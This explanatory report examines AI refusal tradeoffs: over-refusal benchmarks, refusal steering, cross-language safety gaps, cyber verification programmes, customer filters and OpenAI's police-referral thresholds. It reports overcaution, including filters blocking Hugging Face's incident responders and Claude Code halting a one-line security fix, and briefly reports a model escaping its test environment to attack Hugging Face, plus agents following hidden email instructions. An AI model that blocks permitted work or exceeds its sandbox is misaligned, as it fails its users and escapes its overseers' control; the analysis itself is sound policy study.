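Cui and colleagues directly tested what happens when a developer makes its own model more cautious, which neither correlation shows. They added a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, that told models to be helpful and safe. GPT-3.5 Turbo then refused about 35 percentage points more of the toxic prompts and about 55 points more of the harmless ones. For Mistral Large, the increases were about 20 and 10 points. Both models faced a tradeoff, but it was much worse for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

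### Turning up refusals inside one model

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) changed the model's internal activations instead. They recorded activations on 32 prompts the model should refuse and 32 it should answer, then subtracted one average from the other. Adding more of the resulting "direction" to the activations makes the model more likely to refuse. In each of three small models, they found 11 such directions for different kinds of refusal, such as refusing hate speech or requests with missing information.

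The test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each. Gemma 2 9B refused all 200 when the hate speech direction was strengthened. This added 50 correct refusals and 50 wrong ones, so its accuracy stayed at 50%. Across all 33 combinations of model and direction, the best accuracy was 53.5%. The directions mostly changed how the model refused, such as whether it cited safety or claimed not to understand.

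This is good evidence of a tradeoff within one model, but it probably overstates how bad the tradeoff usually is. Joad and colleagues report results at strengths that push models close to refusing everything, and half of their harmless prompts were ones the model already got wrong. Adding a fixed quantity to a model's activations is much cruder than training, which can change how the model tells requests apart.

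Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, show how much a model's refusals depend on its training method. They trained three base models with three methods on closely matched data, then counted how many of XSTest's 250 safe prompts each trained model refused.

| Training method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 6.0% | 0.4% | 17.2% |
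| Copying example answers | 59.6% | 36.0% | 62.4% |
| Copying answers that include reasoning | 42.8% | 0.8% | 24.0% |
| Learning to prefer the better of two answers | 34.4% | 31.6% | 32.0% |

For Gemma, adding reasoning to the training examples cut over-refusal from 36.0% to 0.8% and the success rate of one set of attacks from 31.0% to 7.9%. Better training can therefore reduce both errors, as a better classifier can. The preference method stopped all of those attacks on Gemma, but its over-refusal rate was 31.6%. With the same reasoning method, Llama refused 42.8% of safe prompts, so a developer could not have predicted one model's over-refusal rate from another's.

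### What counts as a wrong refusal

XSTest contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. A typical safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Röttger and colleagues count a response as a full refusal if the model declines or only suggests doing something else. A partial refusal mixes refusing and answering, as when a model warns that killing time at an airport is unsafe and then lists ways to do it.

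They scored the same answers in three ways. By their hand count, Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. A program that searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" counted 48.4% as refusals, and GPT-4, acting as the judge, counted 36% in total. Depending on the scoring method, a developer could report a refusal rate from 36% to 59.6% for the same model. Phrase matching also flagged a helpful answer about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal, because it began by saying sorry about the hamster.

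Newer judges are more consistent about refusals than about unsafe answers. In the audit, the correlation between the two judges' rates was 0.990 for over-refusals but only 0.356 for unsafe answers. One judge found that Llama 3.1 8B answered 0.11% of toxic ToxiGen prompts unsafely, while the other found 1.12%. So an organisation can measure over-refusal fairly reliably, but its estimate of unsafe answers may depend heavily on the judge it picks.

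The choice of prompts can matter even more. Airavata refused 40.70% of harmless prompts on OR-Bench and 50.04% on ToxiGen, but 1.56% on XSTest. The XSTest rates may be nearly twice as high as reported, because the audit's percentages all match whole numbers out of the full set of 450 prompts, and only 250 of those are safe. The label "harmless" is also debatable. OR-Bench used votes from three AI models to decide which prompts were safe, and one prompt that passed asks for questionable tactics to boost academic performance. A model that refuses it might just be applying a stricter policy.

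### Refusals in other languages

Most of these tests are in English, and safety training carries over unevenly to other languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three small models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of text online, such as English and Japanese, but 43.9% in languages with little, such as Yoruba and Khmer. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) reports a larger gap for Llama 3.1 8B, which refused all 100 test prompts in English but 7% in Somali.

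The models in the 23-language study had often detected the harm in a request but did not refuse it. Aziz and colleagues calculated a harmfulness score from the activations and found that it still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. But harmful requests scored lower in the less common languages, so fewer of them reached the level at which the model refuses. The researchers recalibrated the score for each language with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples, then used it to adjust the model as it ran. In the less common languages, the gap between the rates of correct and wrong refusals grew from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points.

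Some newer models have much steadier refusal rates. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of test requests across nine combinations of languages. It also warns that a lower refusal rate does not prove that a model's answers are unsafe. A model that misunderstands a harmful request in Somali may write something useless instead of refusing.

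Over-refusal also varies by language. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models would rewrite hateful text to remove the hate, and found far more wrong refusals in Spanish than in Chinese. The problem has almost disappeared for ordinary medical questions. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of questions across nine languages in *HealMed* (2026), while the older GPT-4o refused 2% in Zulu (8 of 400).

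### Can training hit a stated refusal rate?

A developer can aim for a refusal rate by training several versions of a model, measuring each on the same requests, and releasing the one closest to its target. It can't reliably choose the rate in advance, because there is no known way to calculate how much a change in training will affect refusals.

The result also holds only under the conditions of the test, because a business that builds on the model can change the refusal rate by adding a few words to the prompt. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), a prefix that set the request in a supreme court raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of French OR-Bench prompts about violence from 15% to 40%, even though the court setting should, if anything, have made the requests look more legitimate.

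To know whether it had succeeded, the developer would need a sample of real requests not used in training, and people to check the labels. To estimate a wrong refusal rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points, it would need about 19,000 harmless requests, and as many again for each language or user group reported separately. It should count partial answers separately and publish the rule for counting them. It would also have to measure unsafe answers on a separate set of harmful requests, because a model could meet the 0.5% target and still answer most of the harmful requests.

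A developer that has to meet a numerical risk tolerance will probably want a score and a cutoff in addition to trained refusals. The RISA method adds a score and cutoffs to a finished model without retraining it. A probe scores each request from the model's activations, and the developer uses test data to set one threshold for allowing and another for refusing. The system replaces the model's first response only when the score clearly contradicts it, for instance when the model has answered a request that scores above the refusal threshold. The developer can move the thresholds when its tolerance changes, but must recalibrate them for every new model.

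## Different thresholds for different users

A developer that uses a score and a cutoff can set a different cutoff for each group of users. For example, a request for an exploit is much weaker evidence of an attack when it comes from a penetration tester whose identity and employer the developer has checked than when it comes from a stranger. Anthropic and OpenAI run verification programmes on this principle. Google and Microsoft let business customers choose the cutoff themselves for some kinds of content.

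### One tolerance, two cutoffs

Suppose a request has features, such as the name of a particular exploit, that are 20 times as common in attackers' requests as in everyone else's. Among the general public, 1 request in 100,000 is malicious. The features multiply those odds by 20, so this request has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being malicious. If only 1 in 10 million requests from verified users is malicious, the same request from one of them has about a 1 in 500,000 chance.

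If the developer thinks answering a harmful request is 9,999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the cost rule says to block any request with more than a 1 in 10,000 probability of being harmful, whoever sends it. The developer's tolerance is the same for both users, but the filter blocks the member of the public and answers the verified user because only the first one's request is above that cutoff.

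A classifier that sees only the text gives both requests the same score, so the developer has to set a different cutoff for each group of users. To reach a probability of 1 in 10,000, a public request needs features that are 10 times as common among attackers as among legitimate users, and a verified user's request needs features that are 1,000 times as common. On a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, those ratios correspond to scores of about 0.91 and 0.999. Both cutoffs represent the same probability, so the higher one for verified customers doesn't mean that the company accepts more harm from them.

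By the same arithmetic, vetting must bring the rate of malicious requests below 1 in 200,000 before the developer can answer the request above. That is only half the public rate. For a request whose features are 1,000 times as common among attackers, the rate must be below 1 in 10 million. If a miss would do ten times as much harm, the cutoff falls to 1 in 100,000, and even the original request requires a rate below 1 in 2 million. So it makes sense to have several tiers, with stricter checks for work that looks more like an attack or could do more damage.

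Both inputs are hard to measure. At a rate of 1 in 10 million, the developer would have to examine about 100 million requests to find ten malicious ones. Attackers also have a strong reason to apply. If 1 in 10,000 requests from applicants would be malicious, vetting has to remove 99.9% of the malicious requests to reach 1 in 10 million.

The ratio of 20 can change too. Malware is rare in ordinary conversations, but a malware analyst pastes it in every day. If the features are only twice as common among attackers as among verified analysts, the chance that an analyst's request is malicious falls to 1 in 5 million. A developer that only raises its public classifier's cutoff for verified users will therefore still block some of them unnecessarily.

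### Anthropic's verification programmes

In 2025 Anthropic manually vetted the users it exempted from its weapons filters, looking at whether the organisation was legitimate and followed Anthropic's policies, and how well it protected its information. For cybersecurity, it now has a standing programme with an application portal. The programme had a single level of access until October 2026, and Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three tiers that replaced it.

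| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a vulnerability is real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
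| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Every tier includes recent Opus and Sonnet models and the Mythos models, which are the versions of Fable with fewer safeguards. The two upper tiers allow much of the work classed as high-risk dual-use under Anthropic's four cyber categories. In all three tiers, Anthropic still prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion, physical damage, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. It also warns that approved users may still be blocked from work their tier allows.

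Applicants give up some privacy. An individual must show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number. Members must also let Anthropic retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse. Organisations already exempt from retention for Fable or Mythos can keep that exemption for internal work. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control.

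Higher tiers have stricter security requirements. Defense Access currently requires multi-factor authentication and requires users to replace their API keys (the credentials that software uses to reach the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it will not allow API keys. The upper tiers also require background checks and devices that the organisation controls.

Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs a separate approval for each service, and for now Anthropic does not accept applications for products in which the client can prompt the model directly. This restriction follows from the base-rate argument, because Anthropic has vetted the firm but not the people who would type the requests.

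Approval in cybersecurity also doesn't affect the biology filter. The biology counterpart, the Life Sciences Verification Program, was at a much earlier stage in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the company was working with the US government to give life sciences professionals access to Mythos-class models, and had enrolled its first participants. Other biologists were limited to Opus models. This included principal investigators whom Anthropic had verified for its academic lab plans, because that check only determines who qualifies for the plan and doesn't change the filter.

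### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's programme began as Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red is for authorised security assessments and controlled vulnerability research, and it adds access to models built for cybersecurity, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber. Users need further approval for the newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber.

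A tier's effect depends on the model. OpenAI explains that a user with Blue gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. The cost rule would lead to a similar policy. Each miss is more harmful with a more capable model, which lowers the acceptable probability of harm, so the developer needs to know more about the user.

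The looser setting is also off by default, and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, an approved user has to switch it on before making a request. That seems sensible, because evidence that someone is a security professional is little help in judging requests from an AI agent that is sorting their email and could be following instructions hidden in a message.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a physical security key to sign in. The identity check includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Approval does not include zero data retention, under which OpenAI keeps no record of a customer's requests. Customers have to negotiate that separately.

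The vetting can go wrong. OpenAI removed some individuals' access after it found a technical fault in its verification process, then apologised and asked them to apply again. Its support staff cannot override a failed check or explain why it failed. An applicant turned away by mistake therefore gets even less information than an Instagram user whose appeal fails.

### Filters that customers set themselves

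With verification, the developer still chooses the cutoff, and the customer only shows which group it belongs to. Google and Microsoft leave part of the choice to the businesses that build products on their models. A publisher of crime fiction and a homework site for ten-year-olds can then use the same model with very different filters.

Google's Gemini API, which programmers use to access Google's models, and Microsoft's Azure cloud platform both sort content into four levels, but the levels measure different things.

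| | Google's Gemini API | Microsoft's Azure |
|---|---|---|
| What the level measures | How likely the content is to be harmful | How severe the content is |
| Categories | Harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm |
| Levels | Negligible, low, medium, high | Safe, low, medium, high |
| Default | Off for Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 | Block medium and high (as of 2025) |
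| What the customer cannot change alone | Protections against core harms, such as those to children | Switching the filters off, which needs Microsoft's approval |

The message "you idiot" is almost certainly an insult, but a mild one. Another message might be a joke between friends or a serious threat to stab someone, and the classifier assigns a 10% probability to a threat. A filter based on probability blocks the insult and allows the possible threat, while a filter based on severity allows the insult and blocks the second message if it rates that message as a threat.

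The cost rule needs both the probability and the severity of harm. If the insult does 1 unit of harm and the threat would do 100, allowing the insult causes about 1 unit of harm on average and allowing the threat causes 10. A probability filter set to block only "high" would let the threat through, even though its expected harm is greater. Vertex AI, Google's platform for larger businesses, has offered a setting that combines the two scores. "Medium" also means different things at the two companies, so a customer who moved from Azure to Gemini and kept the same word would change what the filter looks for.

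Within these settings, the customer chooses how much risk to tolerate. That is reasonable for rude or sexual content, because most of the harm falls on the customer's own users and reputation, and the customer knows whether those users are novelists or children. It would work poorly for weapons, where the people harmed have no dealings with the customer. A business that lost sales to wrong blocks and suffered none of the harm from an attack would set the cutoff too high. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore control the weapons and cyber settings themselves.

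The refusals trained into the model remain when a customer switches off an adjustable filter. Even with every category set to "off", the model may still decline to write a violent scene. Under Google's default, only those trained refusals and the fixed protections apply to a customer's users until the customer turns on a filter.

### Defenders blocked during an attack

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's security team tried to investigate by analysing its logs with leading commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

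The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) notes that this part of the disclosure drew more attention than the attack itself. Hugging Face used AI to finish an analysis in hours that would usually take days. It also kept the attacker's data inside the company, along with the passwords and keys mentioned in it. A programme that requires data retention would not have allowed this.

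David Bianco of Cisco's threat research group calls the burden of such blocks a "safety penalty". In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) points out that Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open models, could change models quickly, but most security teams could not. Attackers avoid the penalty because they can pick a model that doesn't refuse. Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and keep a fallback ready, or to use a model that doesn't refuse.

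The developers address this through verification, and Anthropic's Defense Access and OpenAI's Blue tier both cover incident response. But the target for a decision is two days, which is too slow for a team that needs an answer within hours, so the team has to apply before an incident. Large companies with security departments will probably do this, but a firm that has never been attacked may not know that the programme exists.

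The better the unrestricted models are, the less the blocks hinder attackers. Bianco argues that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If so, the blocks keep very little from attackers, and defenders lose little except time by switching to an unrestricted model. If the restricted models are much better, each block hinders defenders more and also keeps more from attackers. In either case, a looser filter for everyone would help both attackers and defenders, while verification can help defenders alone if they get it in time.

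Verification does less for people who don't think of themselves as security professionals. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for easy security improvements in the engineer's own product. Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. According to Anthropic's help page, everyday secure development doesn't require verification, so this was probably a false positive by the company's own standards. The engineer refused to hand over a passport and wait for permission to protect the product, and instead used an open-weight model hosted in the EU to confirm and fix the flaw.

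The engineer also compares the model to a kitchen knife, which anyone can buy without showing ID. The comparison works for a one-line fix but is weaker for a tool that can write a working browser exploit, because one person can use an exploit to attack thousands of strangers at once, which is impossible with a knife.

### Small firms and foreign applicants

Honest applicants can fail these checks because they lack the right documents. A penetration testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or with recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with neither must have at least a year of registration, at least two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Individuals can't apply for that tier, but even if they could, a skilled tester who works alone and has no recent public credit would fail.

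Access also depends on nationality and location. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that Anthropic considers the legal environment an organisation operates in, including the risk that someone could force it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government, so a power company outside the US that wants its own grid tested at that level depends partly on American officials. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region.

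Anthropic replies that it wants to get these capabilities to defenders "as widely as we responsibly can", and that it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, including abroad. The base-rate argument supports part of its caution, because if Anthropic cannot confirm who an applicant is, it has no reason to assume a lower base rate for them than for the public. But a failed check doesn't make the applicant more suspicious than an anonymous member of the public, so it justifies only the ordinary cutoff.

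The burden still falls unevenly. An honest researcher in an excluded country gets the public filter because of where she lives, much as Palestinian users got a lower cutoff from Meta in 2023 because of other people's comments. She and attackers in her country can both use open-weight models, but a similar researcher in an eligible country gets Mythos.

### Stolen accounts and dishonest members

One stolen account can undo much of the benefit of vetting. Suppose 10,000 verified users each make 1,000 requests a month, or 10 million in all, and one of those requests is malicious. If a thief takes over an account and sends 100 malicious requests, the rate rises to about 1 in 100,000, the same as for the public. At that rate, the developer should block the request in the earlier example, but its filter for verified users would allow it.

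This explains why the programmes require so much account security. A physical key is hard to steal from a distance, and an API key that expires after seven days limits how long a thief can use it. OpenAI revokes an individual's access if the account no longer has a qualifying key, and it accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved internet addresses. In 2025 Anthropic was already paying outside firms to watch for leaked credentials.

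None of this stops a member who passes the checks honestly and later misuses the access. To catch such people, Anthropic relies on retained data and has humans review automated flags, and it can narrow or withdraw access at any time. The developer can then stop applying the group's low base rate of malicious requests to an account that behaves strangely. If an account's requests each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being malicious, the cost rule would block nearly all of its dual-use work, whatever its tier.

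OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". OpenAI argues that identity checks and the remaining safeguards together reduce the risk enough to justify giving defenders stronger tools. That judgement depends on benefits as well as harm. A developer might reasonably accept a slightly higher chance of misuse among verified users because a wrong block does more harm when it stops someone defending a hospital's network. The looser cutoff would then reflect a different cost ratio as well as a different base rate, and an outsider could not tell from the cutoff how much each had contributed.

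## OpenAI's rule for reporting users to the police

Blocking a request or closing an account only limits what the user can get from the company. If a conversation suggests that someone is about to be hurt, the company can also tell the police. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT user in British Columbia who had been describing gun violence. The company banned the account but did not contact the police. On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, most of them at a school, and then herself.

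OpenAI had noticed the user about eight months before the attack. Her account met the company's thresholds for human review and for a ban, but not its threshold for a police referral.

### The flag, the ban and the referral

O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the sequence in a letter to the Canadian government on 26 February.

| Threshold | Question | Who applied it | Result in June 2025 |
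|---|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | Might this account be breaking the rules on violence? | Monitoring software | Flagged |
| Ban | Did the user break OpenAI's usage policies? | Human reviewers | Banned |
| Referral | Is there "credible and imminent planning" of violence? | Reviewers, then company leaders | Not referred |

It makes sense for each threshold to be harder to meet than the one before. A mistaken flag takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time. A mistaken ban locks someone out of their account, but they can appeal. A mistaken referral can bring armed officers to an innocent person's home.

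A ban also differs from a referral because it depends on what the user has already written, while a referral depends on a prediction of what the user will do. Someone who writes threats as a joke may clearly break the rules and still be very unlikely to attack anyone. So OpenAI was not necessarily inconsistent when it banned an account without reporting it.

### The disagreement inside OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees debated what to do about the account. Some thought the conversations were a sign of possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided not to. A spokeswoman said the activity did not amount to a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

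The report of the debate comes from unnamed people who spoke to one newspaper. Later lawsuits allege that OpenAI's safety team had judged the user's account a credible risk of gun violence and that the company overruled the team, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI sued over failure to report threat before deadly B.C. shooting* (2026). *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia asked for the conversations and OpenAI refused. They are still private, so outsiders cannot judge whether the employees or the leaders interpreted them more accurately.

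If the Journal's account is right, people at OpenAI read the same conversations and disagreed about whether to call the police. Clearer criteria might have narrowed that disagreement, but someone would still have had to make the final decision. Neither O'Leary's letter nor OpenAI's later description of the process specifies who decides when reviewers and leaders disagree.

The word "imminent" also matters, because the attack came about eight months after the ban. If "imminent" means within days or weeks, the leaders may have applied the rule correctly in June, and the rule was badly suited to someone who becomes dangerous over several months. A company could deal with this by watching such a user for longer, but OpenAI had closed the account. She opened a second one, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. If her later conversations showed that an attack was close, nobody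 at OpenAI had connected them with the earlier ones.

A referral might not have prevented the attack. Local police had already visited the user's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. Given that history, they might have taken a report from OpenAI more seriously or concluded that they had already dealt with the problem.

### Target, means and timing

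OpenAI has not published the full criteria it used in June 2025. Two months after the ban, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said that a small team reviewed users who seemed to be planning to harm others. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company "may refer it to law enforcement".

O'Leary wrote in her letter that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning an attack may never tell ChatGPT the attack's "target, means, and timing". This implies that reviewers had been less likely to refer a user to the police when such details were missing, although the letter does not establish that the old rule required all three.

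A plan that names a victim, a weapon and a date is strong evidence, but few people have a reason to type all three into a chatbot. Someone planning an attack might write at length about a grudge against a former employer and never mention a weapon, or ask about weapons without naming a victim. A rule that requires all three details would miss that person in either case.

Suppose a person planning an attack has a 40% chance of revealing each of the three details, independently of the others. Only 6.4% would reveal all three (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), but 78.4% would reveal at least one. Someone who reveals one detail is probably more likely to reveal the others, so the true share revealing all three could be higher than 6.4%. But it could never exceed 40%, because only 40% reveal any given detail.

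### What changed in February 2026

The Canadian government summoned OpenAI's executives after the Journal's report. O'Leary's letter, which followed their meeting, makes several commitments about referrals and detection, some already in effect. OpenAI's April description, *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), applies the looser criteria without limiting them to Canada.

| | In 2025 | After the changes |
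|---|---|---|
| Stated standard | "Credible and imminent" | "Imminent and credible" |
| Target, means and timing | Missing details apparently counted against a referral | The user need not state them |
| Wording of the policy | OpenAI "may" refer a case | OpenAI notifies the police |
| Help with hard cases | A small trained team | Mental health and behavioural experts as well |
| Contact with Canadian police | No dedicated channel mentioned | A direct point of contact |
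| The account banned in June 2025 | Not referred | OpenAI would refer it |

OpenAI kept the same two adjectives in its standard, but it says that an account that fell short of the old threshold would meet the new one. Someone who read only the stated standard would not know that the threshold had changed.

O'Leary wrote on 26 February that OpenAI had brought in the experts to refine its criteria "several months ago", which suggests that the work began before the attack. If the looser criteria were in force before the attack, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned for violence. The letter does not mention such a review, only that OpenAI would refer the account "if it were discovered today". A developer that loosens its referral threshold should probably recheck recent cases that fell just short of the old one, since the people involved may still be dangerous.

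OpenAI also promised to periodically assess the thresholds its automated systems use to detect possible violence. That could help with other users, but a lower threshold would not have changed what happened to this user's first account, which the systems had already flagged. The promise to get better at recognising banned users who return is more relevant, because OpenAI's existing system for that failed to connect her second account to the first in time.

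### How many false reports would a looser rule add?

OpenAI says it would now refer the account to the police, so the new rule catches one case that the old rule missed. Any sufficiently loose rule would also catch it, including one that reported every flagged user. Judging the change also requires knowing how many harmless people the new rule reports.

An example with invented figures shows how quickly that number can grow when real attackers are rare. It makes four assumptions:

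- Reviewers look at 100,000 flagged accounts a year.
- Ten of the accounts belong to people who are planning an attack.
- Each of those ten has a 40% chance of revealing each of the three details, as before.
- Each of the other users has a 5% chance of mentioning each detail, for example in fiction, in a game or in anger, and these chances are also independent.

| Rule for a referral | Planned attackers reported, out of 10 | Harmless people reported |
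|---|---|---|
| All three details | 0.6 | about 12 |
| At least two details | 3.5 | about 725 |
| Any one detail | 7.8 | about 14,260 |

The loosest rule catches about seven more people planning an attack than the strictest rule does. It also leads to reports on about 14,250 more harmless people, or roughly 2,000 for each additional attacker caught.

Reviewers who read the whole conversation should do much better than a rule that counts details. A novelist may mention a victim, a weapon and a date, and a reviewer can usually see that the text is fiction. If reviewers could dismiss 99% of the harmless people who mentioned any one detail, without dismissing any attackers, they would report about 143 harmless people and eight attackers. That is a large improvement, but about 95% of the referrals would still be mistaken.

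OpenAI could replace these assumptions with real figures by applying its old and new criteria to the same sample of past flagged accounts and counting the extra referrals. The sample should exclude the known case, because OpenAI had already seen it when it described what the new criteria would do.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI published its first count of referrals to law enforcement, reporting more than 200 between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters and no breakdown by country, type of threat or outcome. Readers therefore cannot tell from the count whether referrals rose after the criteria changed, or how many were justified.

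OpenAI wrote that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports as examples. One is about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his young son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

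The referral may have saved a child's life if the accusation is true, but if it is false, an innocent man lost nearly two months of freedom. Either way, we can learn little about the 200 from this case, because he was arrested around 20 June (54 days before his release), and the quarter had not yet begun.

For comparison, OpenAI made 126,597 child-safety reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. That is about 63,000 a quarter, or roughly 300 for every referral about violence. Much of the difference may be because software can check an uploaded image against a list of known abuse images but has no similar list for identifying a person's intentions.

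OpenAI also announced new steps short of a ban or a referral. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens several times (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). A mistaken pause does far less damage than a mistaken police visit, so OpenAI can pause accounts on weaker evidence. But a user who is cut off loses any calming effect the conversation might have had, and can take the same thoughts to another chatbot.

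### Should companies report more people?

Canadian law professor Michael Geist, in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, agrees that in hindsight it would have been better to report the Tumbler Ridge user. But he warns that lower reporting thresholds would encourage companies to monitor their users more closely and could expose people to needless police investigations. He also doubts that such a rule would stay limited to chatbots. Technology companies also handle text messages, emails and documents stored online, so the same reasoning could apply to almost everything people write.

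Needless police visits do harm even when nobody is arrested. OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause individuals and families. That distress is probably worst for people already in a mental health crisis.

Reporting may also discourage people from seeking help. Some people have violent thoughts that they would never act on, and they may find it easier to tell a chatbot than a doctor. If they expect a police visit, they may say nothing, and the chatbot can't direct them to support. A careful attacker can switch to an open-weight model on a private computer, where no company can see the conversation. If careful attackers leave but harmless users don't, a larger share of referrals will be mistaken. The size of these effects is hard to measure because people who stay silent leave no record.

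The argument for reporting more users starts from the harm that a missed attacker can do. Under the loosest reporting rule in the example, about 1 in 1,800 reported people is planning an attack. Someone who thinks an attack is 10,000 times as bad as a needless police visit would accept that ratio under the earlier cost rule, provided every justified report prevents an attack. If police prevent only one in ten of these attacks, they prevent one for about every 18,000 people reported, and the same person should reject the reporting rule. The right threshold therefore depends partly on how well the police respond, which OpenAI does not control.

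Police can also check things that a chatbot company can't, such as whether the user owns a gun or has threatened anyone before. In Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI had the conversations and the police knew about the guns and the earlier visits, but neither had all of this information. A company can therefore refer a user so that police can make a better-informed check. This justifies reporting on weaker evidence, provided the police start by reviewing what they already know instead of immediately sending officers to the user's door.

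OpenAI's incentives now probably favour more reporting. It may face lawsuits and new regulation if it fails to report an attacker, but if it reports someone who poses no threat, that person suffers most of the harm. A company that considered only the consequences for itself would report too many people.

Geist proposes that companies publish their criteria for escalating cases, along with yearly totals of their disclosures to the authorities. If the government finds the criteria too strict, it could set uniform ones. He would judge a company by whether it had a sound process and followed it. Publishing the criteria would have let Canadians debate OpenAI's rule before the attack, though it would not settle where the threshold should be.

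### Self-harm

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement", because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. ChatGPT instead encourages users who may harm themselves to contact a crisis line, a professional or someone they trust.

The policy still seems to apply after the changes of 2026, at least for adults. OpenAI's April description mentions police referrals only for harm to others. For self-harm, it lists crisis resources and, in the most serious cases, advice to seek emergency help. But the company did not repeat its explicit 2025 statement, which leaves it some room to change the practice.

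It is reasonable to treat self-harm differently from planned violence. A mistaken report about planned violence harms one person in the hope of protecting others. With self-harm, an unwanted police visit harms the person OpenAI wants to protect, who may then stop asking for help. Still, a rule against referral will sometimes leave a person in danger when a visit could have saved them.

OpenAI has tried to reduce that risk by contacting people other than the police. If its systems and reviewers find signs that a teenager is in acute distress, it may alert a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's, without sharing the conversation. In April it was also planning to let adults name a trusted contact who could receive a notification. Since July, parents with linked accounts have also received an alert when OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence. (The Tumbler Ridge user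 was 18 when she died, so she may have been a minor when OpenAI banned her.)

The police can still obtain information about a suicidal user by requesting it. OpenAI (2026) allows disclosure to the authorities in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury to "a person", which would include the user. OpenAI received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. It received 28 in the first half of 2026. These requests are separate from the 200 referrals that OpenAI made on its own initiative.

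Some cases don't fit neatly into either category. A person may want to kill others and then die, but tell a chatbot only about wanting to die. A reviewer who treats the conversation as self-harm would follow the more private route and could miss the danger to others.

### Lawsuits and Canadian rules

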